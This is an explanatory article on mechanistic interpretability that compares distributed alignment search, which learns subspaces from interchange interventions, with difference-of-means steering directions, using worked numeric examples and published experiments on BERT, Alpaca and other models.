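# Learning the subspace that carries a causal variable: interchange interventions compared with difference-of-means directions

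## Activations, causal variables and two ways of changing them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a trained neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs by studying the network's internals. Much of this work concerns activations, where an activation is the vector of numbers that one component of the network computes for a given input. Researchers look in activations for variables, such as which of two names came first in a sentence or whether a film review is favourable. To test whether an activation encodes such a variable, they can change the activation and observe the output.

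It is harder to decide which part of an activation to change. One approach copies part of an activation from one input's run into another's (an interchange intervention) and learns by optimisation which part to copy. The usual alternative subtracts the average activations of two contrasting groups of inputs and treats the result, the difference-of-means direction, as the part that carries the variable. The two methods can pick out different parts of the same activation. Since 2023, researchers have also disputed whether the optimised method can select a part that changes the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

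### Directions, subspaces and projections

An activation of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. For example, when *d* = 2, an activation could be **a** = (3, 1). A direction is a vector of length 1, such as **v** = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of **a** onto **v** gives the coordinate of **a** along **v**, which measures how far **a** lies in that direction. We calculate it by multiplying matching entries and adding: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The activation is the sum of a part along **v**, 2.6**v** = (1.56, 2.08), and a remainder at right angles to **v**, (1.44, −1.08). Changing the coordinate from 2.6 to 3.8 while keeping the remainder gives (3.72, 1.96), which differs from the original activation only along **v**.

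A subspace generalises this to several directions. It contains every sum of multiples of *k* chosen directions, so a single direction spans a subspace of dimension 1. If the *k* directions have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and form the rows of a matrix *A*, then π = *A*ᵀ*A* projects onto the subspace. The vector π**a** is the part of the activation **a** inside the subspace, and **a** − π**a** is the rest.

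Activations in language models are vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point with a position along each of thousands of directions, many of which correspond to some property of the input that helps with prediction.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Much of the field's vocabulary for this design comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes an update from the current vector **x** and adds it, giving **x** + layer(**x**). An early layer's contribution therefore stays available to later layers unless something cancels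 it. A final matrix converts the vector after the last layer into scores for the next token. In GPT-2 (2019), *Talking Heads* found features that earlier layers write into low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read. Work on newer models starts from a similar picture. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) searches Llama for low-dimensional subspaces that behave like the variables of an addition algorithm.

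Layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer first applies a matrix and a simple non-linear function to the residual vector, producing a hidden activation **h**. This activation is usually several times longer than the residual vector, and its entries are the layer's neurons. A second matrix, W_out, maps **h** back to the length of the residual vector, and the layer adds the result, W_out**h**, to the residual stream.

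This second step discards information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that the hidden activation affects the rest of the model only through W_out. Suppose that **h** has three entries, the residual stream has two, and W_out has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The hidden activation (2, 1, 3) then gives the output (5, 4). Adding 2 × (1, 1, −1) changes the hidden activation to (4, 3, 1), but the output is still (5, 4). The direction of (1, 1, −1) belongs to the nullspace of W_out, the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero. The directions at right angles to the nullspace form the row space, and only the part of a change that lies in the row space affects the output. A matrix with more columns than rows always has a nullspace, so when the hidden activation is four times as long as the residual vector, W_out discards at least three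 quarters of its dimensions. The activation along a discarded direction can still vary with the input, and can even track a variable perfectly.

### A variable in a hypothesised algorithm

A causal variable is part of an algorithm that a researcher proposes, and the network may or may not contain anything that corresponds to it. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an algorithm that takes two truth values, *p* and *q*, stores them in intermediate variables V₁ and V₂, and returns "true" if both are true and "false" otherwise. V₁ is a causal variable because changing it can change the answer. On the input (false, true), the algorithm returns "false", but overwriting V₁ with "true" makes the algorithm return "true".

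A researcher can also take the new value of V₁ from a second input instead of setting it by hand. The second input is called the source, and the input whose run the researcher changes is called the base. With base (false, true) and source (true, true), V₁ takes the value "true" from the source, V₂ keeps the value "true" from the base, and the algorithm returns "true", which is the counterfactual label for this pair and this variable.

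The counterfactual label can differ from the correct answers to both inputs. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the base is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The second option is correct, so the answer is C. The source is another question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D. Its fourth option is correct, so the answer is D. If the variable is the position of the correct option, taking "fourth" from the source and leaving the rest of the base unchanged gives the label A. If the altered model answered D, the intervention would have transferred the source's answer instead of the position.

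The theory of causal abstraction connects an algorithm to a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines this connection relative to a proposed matching between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. The algorithm abstracts the network when interventions on the variables and the corresponding interventions on the parts lead to the same results. Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so in practice researchers report the share of interventions on which the two agree.

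### Swapping a component, and why the component is often the wrong unit

An interchange intervention, often called activation patching, is the network's counterpart to taking V₁ from a second input. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it on a whole component. In their example, we run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activation of one component. We then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark stands. The Eiffel Tower sentence is the source and the Colosseum sentence is the base.

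How much the experiment reveals depends on the size of the piece one swaps. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 example shows this on a network small enough to check by hand. It receives *p* and *q* as 0 or 1 and computes two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

h₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

Its score is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive score means "true". It classifies all four inputs correctly. To test whether h₁ carries V₁, we copy its value from the source (1, 1), with hidden activation (0.60, 1.28), into the base (0, 1), with hidden activation (−0.34, 0.94). This gives (0.60, 0.94) and a score of −0.26, which means "false". The counterfactual label is "true", so h₁ fails the test.

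Swapping h₁ produces the wrong label on only one of the sixteen ordered pairs of base and source, so a researcher who sampled a few pairs might well have missed the failure. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating causal variables, cautions that high agreement supports a proposed match on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

Swapping both neurons also fails to isolate V₁, because it takes V₂ from the source as well. The hidden activation then equals the source's, so the network always gives the source's answer. For the base (1, 0) and the source (1, 1), that answer is "true", but taking only V₁ from the source should leave the result "false", since *q* is still false.

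The variables *p* and *q* do match directions in the hidden activation space, but these directions are not aligned with individual neurons. The activation's coordinate along (0.94, 0.34) equals *p* exactly, and its coordinate along (−0.34, 0.94) equals *q*. In the failed pair, the coordinate along the first direction is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. Setting the base's coordinate to 1 changes its activation from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), which raises the score to 0.08, and the network outputs "true". Swapping this coordinate gives the right label on all sixteen pairs.

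In trained networks, a single neuron usually seems to take part in representing several concepts, an observation that Geiger and colleagues (2025) trace back to the 1980s. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that swapping neurons assumes the variable sits in a particular set of them, while representations are often spread over overlapping directions. Swapping a whole component, on the other hand, changes too much. Muratore and Mathis call swapping an entire residual vector a crude baseline, because one such vector probably carries more variables than it has dimensions. A subspace is the natural unit to swap because it can include directions that combine many neurons, and swapping it still leaves most of the activation unchanged.

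### Adding a vector and setting a coordinate

Steering is one of two ways to use a candidate direction. It adds the same vector **u** to the activation of every input while the model runs, **a** → **a** + **u**. Geiger and colleagues (2025) list several studies that control what language models write by adding such vectors to the residual stream. The vector often comes from a difference of means.

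A subspace swap instead replaces the base activation's coordinates in a subspace with the source's. For one direction **v**, it changes the base activation **b** to **b** + (**v**·**s** − **v**·**b**)**v**, where **s** is the source activation. The amount added is set by the difference between the two coordinates, so it depends on both inputs and is zero when the coordinates already agree. For a larger subspace, Muratore and Mathis write the result as π**s** + (*I* − π)**b**, where π projects onto the subspace and *I* is the identity matrix. This takes the source's contents inside the subspace and keeps the base's contents outside it.

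The small network shows how much the two operations can differ even when they use the same direction. To make V₁ true, steering adds (0.94, 0.34) to every hidden activation, which raises the V₁ coordinate by 1. The swap instead sets that coordinate to 1, its value for any source in which *p* is true.

| Input (*p*, *q*) | Label once V₁ is true | Score after steering | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
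| (0, 0) | false | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| (0, 1) | true | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| (1, 0) | false | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| (1, 1) | true | 1.36 | 0.08 |

Where *p* was false, the two methods make the same change. Where *p* was already true, steering pushes the coordinate to 2, a value that no input produces, and for (1, 0) the answer flips to "true" although *q* is false. No other fixed vector would solve this, because the score is a plain sum and any fixed vector raises all four scores by the same amount. The score for (0, 1) must rise by more than 1.20 for the answer to become "true", but the answer for (1, 0) stays "false" only if its score rises by no more than about 0.52.

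Steering can still be useful, since people mostly use it to shift behaviour and seldom to set a variable exactly. However, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hold that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the model, while control alone does not imply a successful interchange analysis. Steering can move an activation to values that no input produces, and it may even change a component that has the same value for every input. Swapping that component between inputs would change nothing, so the effect of steering it cannot show how the network normally processes inputs.

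The choice of direction is also separate from the choice of operation. We can swap the coordinate along a difference-of-means direction, or steer with a direction learned by optimising on swaps. If an experiment changes both the direction and the operation, we cannot tell which one caused the difference in results.

### The assumption that variables are linear

Both procedures look for variables in directions or flat subspaces. Their justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the features of their inputs as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are.

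The strong version of the hypothesis has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which small recurrent networks stored token position in concentric layers, and work from 2025 in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B placed the days of the week on a circle. A circle fits in a two-dimensional subspace but not in a single direction. The concentric layout is harder to handle, and Geiger and colleagues (2025) count it among the cases where rotating the activation may not be enough and a non-linear change of coordinates is needed. They consider the hypothesis too restrictive to build into a theory.

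The weak version has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. The choice of feature alone can decide the outcome. In a 2023 study of a model trained on Othello games, linear classifiers applied to the activations reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99 per cent when distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's.

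*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that classes can be linearly separable even when there is no consistent direction along which one could manipulate the concept. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A classifier can show that a variable is present in an activation, but only an intervention can show that later computation depends on it. Lee and colleagues find that much of the literature nonetheless assumes linearity to justify using linear tools.

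The claim that a linear subspace carries a particular variable is an assumption. Even if it holds, a high-dimensional activation contains infinitely many directions that correlate with the variable. Later layers depend on some of these directions, W_out maps some to zero, and some also carry a second variable. Which procedure finds the part of the activation that carries one variable alone?

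## Distributed alignment search: learning a subspace from swaps

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from an arbitrary subspace and adjusts it by gradient descent until swapping its contents produces the outputs predicted by the hypothesised algorithm. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Earlier work had matched each variable to a group of neurons and tested candidate groups one at a time, which is impractical in large networks.

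### One training step

A researcher first chooses the variable to look for, the layer and token position at which to intervene, and the number of dimensions *k* of the subspace. The hypothesised algorithm supplies a counterfactual label for each pair of base and source inputs. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the two activations at the chosen place, h_source and h_base.
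2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix *R*, which re-expresses them along a new set of perpendicular axes.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base activation with the source's.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of *R* to return to the original axes. The new activation is h′.
5. Put h′ into the base run in place of h_base and compute the remaining layers.
6. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, and change *R* slightly so that the label becomes more probable.

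Steps 2 to 4 reduce to one line. If the first *k* rows of *R* form the columns of a matrix *V*, then

h′ = h_base + *VV*ᵀ(h_source − h_base)

*ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models by editing their activations, gives the same formula in terms of *V*ᵀ. Multiplying the difference between the activations by *V*ᵀ gives *k* numbers, one for each learned direction. Multiplying these by *V* gives a vector of the original dimension. *VV*ᵀ is therefore the projection π, and the formula is the subspace swap with *V* to be learned.

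The swap depends on *V* only through *VV*ᵀ. If we rotate the *k* directions among themselves, *V* changes but *VV*ᵀ does not, so the network's output stays the same. DAS can therefore identify a subspace, but when *k* is greater than 1 the individual columns of *V* are arbitrary. Even a single direction has an arbitrary sign, since **v** and −**v** give the same swap. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model compares numbers, sets the sign afterwards so that the coordinate increases with the number it represents.

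Gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy loss. For *N* pairs, where yᵢ* is the counterfactual label of pair *i*, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ* | baseᵢ, with h′ᵢ in place of h_baseᵢ)

This is small when the network assigns a high probability to every counterfactual label. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the label:

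IIA = (1/*N*) × (number of pairs whose output after the swap is yᵢ*)

IIA changes only when an output flips, so it provides no useful gradient. Training uses the loss instead because it changes smoothly.

DAS trains only *R*, passing gradients back through the later layers while the network's weights stay frozen. Its loss comes from an older method, interchange intervention training, which changes the weights until the network fits a chosen algorithm. A good match after that training reflects what the researcher put in. Because DAS does not change the weights, the frozen layers must already be able to produce every output that a swap causes. This does not by itself show that they compute the output that way on ordinary inputs, and DAS can raise IIA even on a network with random weights if its hidden layer is large enough.

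### Undoing a 20-degree rotation

In Geiger and colleagues' two-neuron network for "*p* and *q*", each neuron mixes *p* and *q*, but the directions (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94) separate them. The values 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, the angle by which the first layer rotates the input (*p*, *q*). Training must find the *R* that rotates the hidden activation back by the same angle. The first rotated coordinate is then *p* and the second is *q*, so swapping the first transfers only *p*.

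Geiger and colleagues set this rotation by hand, but we can also work out what results an optimiser would get at different angles. A rotation in two dimensions has one parameter, the angle θ, and the direction to swap is (cos θ, sin θ). The table gives the result of swapping that direction at several angles, with V₁ (the truth value of *p*) as the variable to transfer.

| Angle | Direction swapped | Score for base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Correct labels out of 16 pairs |
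|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0), the neuron h₁ | −0.26 | 15 |
| 10° | (0.98, 0.17) | −0.06 | 15 |
| 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08 | 16 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.08 | 12 |
| 90° | (0, 1), the neuron h₂ | −0.86 | 11 |

On the pair in the third column, the 45-degree direction does as well as the 20-degree one. However, the network's score, h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, depends only on the coordinate along the 45-degree direction, (0.71, 0.71). Swapping that coordinate therefore copies the source's whole score and its answer, just as swapping both neurons does, and the swap fails on pairs such as the base (1, 0) with the source (1, 1). DAS can distinguish a variable from the final answer only if the training pairs include cases like this.

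Every angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the right label on all sixteen pairs, so even a perfect IIA doesn't determine the exact direction. The angle with the lowest loss can also fall outside this range. If we convert each score *z* into a probability of "true" with the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), the average loss is lowest near 10 degrees, where one pair still has the wrong label by a small margin. The scores are all close to zero, so making the correct outputs more confident reduces the loss more than correcting the last wrong one. With scores ten times as large, the minimum would lie inside the range that labels every pair correctly.

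### Hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on small networks trained on a task from research on relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). They represented the objects as random vectors and trained a network with three hidden layers, which reached perfect accuracy even on vectors it had not seen.

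A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and we take the left relation from (A, B, C, D), the left pair counts as unequal and the counterfactual label is "false". A network could also solve the task while storing other information at a given layer, so Geiger and colleagues tried two alternative algorithms. One stores only the left relation, and the other stores the identity of the first object and computes the rest in the last step. The table shows the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspace they tried, along with two searches restricted to neurons.

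| Method and hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, both relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DAS, left relation only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| DAS, identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Brute-force search over neurons, both relations | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Nearest neuron-aligned choice, both relations | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Chance is about 0.50. In layer 1, swapping the two learned subspaces reproduces all of the algorithm's answers, and even a one-dimensional subspace per variable reaches 0.88. By layer 3, the search no longer finds subspaces for the two variables, plausibly because the network has already combined the two relations and keeps only the answer. A swap would then copy the source's answer, which would match the counterfactual label about half the time because the right-hand relation in the source is unrelated to the one in the base.

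The gap between 1.00 and 0.60 overstates the learned subspace's advantage over sets of neurons. The brute-force search considered only windows of adjacent neurons, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 and trying them all would be far too slow. Rounding the learned rotation until each new axis coincides with one neuron gives the nearest neuron-aligned choice. Its IIA is 0.73, so the brute-force search had missed a better set of neurons. Still, no set of neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried came close to the learned subspace. The figures are the best of three runs and come from the training data, but with 640,000 training pairs and a 16 × 16 rotation, there is little room for memorising individual pairs.

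The subspace for the left relation could hold the relation itself, or it could hold the two objects and let later layers compare them. To find out which, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace to transfer the identity of the first object. The second rotation reached only 0.50 to 0.51, which suggests that the network had already discarded the objects and kept the relation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) later repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with maps more flexible than a rotation.

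### MoNLI: perfect transfer of a relation that splits into two words

The same test came out differently in 2023, when Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to BERT, a 2018 language model that they had fine-tuned on the Monotonicity Natural Language Inference benchmark (MoNLI). Each example has two sentences that differ in one word, and the model must decide whether the first entails the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments", since they might be playing drums.

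A short program solves the task with two variables. One records whether the first word entails the second, and the other records whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the program reverses the relation between the words. Geiger and colleagues looked for these variables in the 768-number vector at the marker token that provides the input to BERT's final classifier. In layer 9, swaps of the two variables reached an IIA of 1.00 with a subspace size of 256 for each variable. Swaps of the word relation alone reached 1.00 in that layer with every size they tried, from 64 to 256.

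Geiger and colleagues concluded that the layer 9 subspace held the identities of the two words separately, because a second rotation inside it could transfer the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Swapping both words can also change their relation. If the base pair is "car" and "taxi" and the source pair is "sitar" and "instrument", copying in the two source words turns a pair without entailment into a pair with it, provided that a later part of the network still compares the words. A subspace holding only the already computed relation would give the same result.

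Perfect IIA therefore showed that the subspace contains enough information to determine the relation, but not whether the network had already computed it. The second test is also limited, because BERT outputs only two labels and swapping a word's identity can be detected only through its effect on entailment. An encoding that lost the exact word but kept its place in the hierarchy of general and specific terms might well pass.

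### Choosing the size of the subspace

In DAS the researcher sets *k* by hand. A subspace that is too small may leave out part of the variable, while swapping a large one can also change other variables, as swapping the whole activation does. For an activation with 1,024 entries, trying every size would mean training 1,024 separate rotations, so in practice people try a few sizes and compare the IIAs.

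Comparing subspace sizes does not always show how many dimensions a model uses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried seven sizes from 1 to 32 dimensions in a search for directions that separate correct from incorrect samples. All the models scored best with 5 dimensions or fewer. However, for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the scores ranged only from 0.935 to 0.944 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so size made little difference. The study also evaluated its swaps with a separate classifier on stored activations and did not run the altered activations through the rest of the language model. Its result therefore concerns how many dimensions that classifier needs, which may differ from the number the model uses.

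Boundless DAS makes the size a learned quantity. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the fixed cut-off after *k* coordinates with a soft mask. Each rotated coordinate *i* receives a weight *Mᵢ* between 0 and 1, and the new coordinate is a mixture: *Mᵢ* times the source's value plus (1 − *Mᵢ*) times the base's. For a variable whose coordinates lie between the boundaries *c* and *d*,

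*Mᵢ* = σ((*i* − *c*)/β) × σ((*d* − *i*)/β)

where σ is the logistic function and β is a temperature that controls how blurred the boundaries are. Suppose that *c* = 0 and *d* = 2.5. With β = 1, the first four coordinates have weights of 0.60, 0.55, 0.36 and 0.18. Moving *d* changes all of them a little, so gradient descent can tell in which direction the boundary should move. With β = 0.1, the weights are 1.00, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00, which is almost an ordinary swap of two coordinates. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training and rounded the weights to 0 or 1 for the final evaluation.

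In their experiments, successful runs ended with each variable in 5 to 10 per cent of the available dimensions, and IIA held steady while the subspace shrank. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found much larger subspaces when it used Boundless DAS to find the carry digit in addition. In two checkpoints with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions, about half the space. Swapping a subspace that large transfers much more than one binary digit unless the training pairs keep everything else equal. The study matched the preceding digit and the carry leaving the column, but its evaluation used only 64 held-out pairs.

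A large subspace also has many parameters to fit, and even a small one can overfit if there are few pairs. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, a fit on 16 examples reached a perfect IIA on those examples but only 0.69 on new ones, so the study used 128. Two runs can also find noticeably different directions that work about equally well. When the study retrained one direction from a second starting point, the two directions for two-digit numbers were almost parallel (cosine 0.99) and had the same held-out IIA of 0.94. For three-digit numbers, the cosine fell to 0.82, and the IIAs were 0.86 and 0.80.

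### Alpaca and the price task

Wu and colleagues built Boundless DAS to study a model much larger than BERT. They chose Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, released in 2023. They told it to answer "yes" if an item's price lay between two given amounts and "no" otherwise, with all amounts between 0 and 9.99 dollars. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time after they excluded very narrow and very wide price ranges. They considered four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm and the approximate IIA for a random rotation.

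| Algorithm | Variable to transfer | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

One of the training pairs shows why the swap does more than copy an answer. The base has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and a price of $1.50, and the source has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The answer to both is "no". But the source price is above its lower bound and the base price is below its upper bound, so putting the source's value for "above the lower bound" into the base gives the label "yes". A subspace that carried only the final answer would get this pair wrong.

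The IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy. This can happen because a swap occasionally replaces a faulty intermediate value with a correct one. Each IIA is the maximum over seven layers, many token positions and three training runs, so selection inflates it somewhat. Selection helped all four hypotheses, however, and the two boundary algorithms still scored well above the other two, despite a lower baseline. At the tenth layer and a token just after the price, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut the IIA for both boundaries from 0.83 to 0.53.

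Wu and colleagues also tested the subspaces outside the conditions in which they had learned them. They trained a rotation with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and applied it unchanged to the range 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences before the instruction, and also 0.83 when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The "True" and "False" result is more informative, because a direction that merely raised the probability of the word "yes" should not have transferred. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the best IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that the model compares prices with bounds in these cases too and goes wrong somewhere else.

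The evidence favours boundary checks over the two rival algorithms, but only four candidates were compared, and the first candidate is part of the second. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) later used DAS on a related problem, testing separate variables for the difference in number and the difference in unit when a model compares two quantities. It describes the outcome as a set of heuristics, a looser account than the small logical program that Wu and colleagues proposed for Alpaca.

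Sometimes several hypotheses succeed at once. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models choose a pronoun for someone already mentioned in a text. A model might look up the pronoun the text used for that person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow the stereotype for the person's occupation. On Gemma 2 9B (2024), Boundless DAS found subspaces with IIAs of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 for these three mechanisms. But in the data for this search, two mechanisms often predicted the same pronoun, so a subspace could score well for one mechanism by carrying another. Trinley and colleagues then froze the rotations and tested each on data built to separate the mechanisms. Across the models, the recency rotation behaved differently from the other two, but the scores for lookup and stereotype rose and fell together across the test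 data, which suggests that their subspaces overlapped.

### One-dimensional subspaces for syntax

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS with a one-dimensional subspace, the smallest possible, to test whether a multilingual model processes the grammar of different languages with shared machinery. The study covers mGPT, Tiny Aya and two Llama 3.2 models on fifteen languages and three constructions. One construction is subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which call for "is" and "are". The other two are pronoun gender and questions such as "I know what she saw", where the object has moved to the front.

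For each language, layer and position in the sentence, they learned a single direction in the residual stream, training for only 100 steps of four examples each. They then used the direction from one language to swap activations in another, and measured how much the swap raised the probability of the source's word and lowered the probability of the base's word. This measures the size of the shift, so its values are not comparable with IIA.

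Directions learned in one language also worked in others. Their effect was significantly larger than in two controls, one that used unrelated words ("dog" and "run") as the possible continuations and one that used the other two constructions. Transfer was weaker between languages with greater syntactic distance, for every construction and at every position tested. Whether two languages belonged to the same family predicted transfer less reliably, and it made no significant difference for the object questions.

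These pairs are a weaker test than those in the price task because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the feature of interest, so the counterfactual label is always the source's own continuation. A direction that carried "are" as the next word would pass as easily as one that carried plurality. Boguraev and colleagues addressed this by replacing "is" and "are" with "has" and "have" at test time. The directions still transferred across languages significantly better than the controls for subject–verb agreement, but for object questions their advantage over unrelated words was not significant at most positions.

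Even where transfer succeeds, the learned direction captures only the contrast in the training pairs. English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for exactly two. Boguraev and colleagues point out that if a direction for grammatical number learned from English worked poorly in Arabic, the dual might be the reason, but DAS would not reveal the dual itself.

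## The difference-of-means direction and where it departs from a learned subspace

DAS needs counterfactual labels and a search that runs gradients through the network. A difference of means needs only a set of activations and the value of the variable for each one. For a binary variable *Z* and an activation **h**, the difference-of-means direction is

**d** = mean(**h** | *Z* = 1) − mean(**h** | *Z* = 0)

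Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3) when *Z* = 1, and (0, 3) and (2, 1) when *Z* = 0. The two means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so **d** = (3, 0). The second entry varies from input to input, but its average is 2 in both groups, so it cancels in the difference.

The activations often come from matched texts, such as one question followed by two opposite answers. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same **d**. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. Activation Addition subtracts a single pair, so its vector contains every difference between the two texts. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, which tends to cancel differences that vary between pairs and keeps those that recur.

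When there is no contrasting group, the usual substitute is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show a behaviour, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. If a share *p* of the dataset shows the behaviour, the result is (1 − *p*)**d**, which is shorter than **d** but points the same way.

### Finding a direction and using it

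One can also project **d** out, instead of steering with it or swapping the coordinate along it. If **v** is **d** divided by its length, this replaces **h** with **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses both addition and projection to test whether a direction encodes truth. If it does, adding the direction should make a model accept a false statement, and projecting it out should make the model reject a true one. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists further operations, such as multiplying the activation by a matrix before adding a vector.

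Any of these operations can use a direction from averaging, a classifier or DAS, although people tend to associate averaging with adding and optimising with swapping. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, **d** and a one-dimensional DAS subspace each consist of 4,096 numbers, since DAS implementations such as the one in *MIB* (2025) learn only the *k* directions they need rather than the full rotation matrix. The vector **d** depends only on the activations and their labels, while the DAS direction also depends on what the network outputs after a swap.

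Four small cases show when this matters. The first three use a swap and vary the direction, while the last holds the direction fixed and varies the operation. In each case, we assume that later layers read a variable's value from the sign of its coordinate or from the nearest activation that an input produces.

### A second variable that correlates with the first

Let **h** = (*Z*, *C*), where both variables take the values 1 and −1. Each value of *Z* occurs on half the inputs, and *C* equals *Z* on three quarters of them, so E[*ZC*] = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The average of *C* is then 0.5 when *Z* = 1 and −0.5 when *Z* = −1, which gives

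**d** = (1, 0.5) − (−1, −0.5) = (2, 1)

We now swap *Z* from the source (−1, −1) into the base (1, 1) along the difference-of-means direction, whose unit vector is **v** = (2, 1)/√5. The source's coordinate along **v** is −3/√5 and the base's is 3/√5, so the swap adds −6/5 × (2, 1) = (−2.4, −1.2) to the base. The result is (−1.4, −0.2), in which both *Z* and *C* have changed sign. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (−1, 1), which changes *Z* alone.

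| Base | Source | Swap along **d** | Swap of the first coordinate | Error along **d** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | (−1, 1) | *C* flips |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2) | (−1, 1) | none |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0.2, −1.4) | (−1, −1) | *Z* stays positive |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.6, −1.8) | (−1, −1) | none |

Swapping along **d** gives the right signs on 12 of the 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, a failure rate of 25 per cent. The rate rises to 31 per cent when we draw the base and the source at random from the skewed data, because the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the most common.

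Swaps along any direction within 22.5 degrees of the first axis give the right signs on every pair, but **d** is 26.6 degrees away from that axis. In general **d** = (2, 2ρ), where ρ = E[*ZC*], so swaps along it start to fail when ρ exceeds about 0.41. With balanced data, ρ = 0 and **d** = (2, 0), so averaging and optimising find the same direction.

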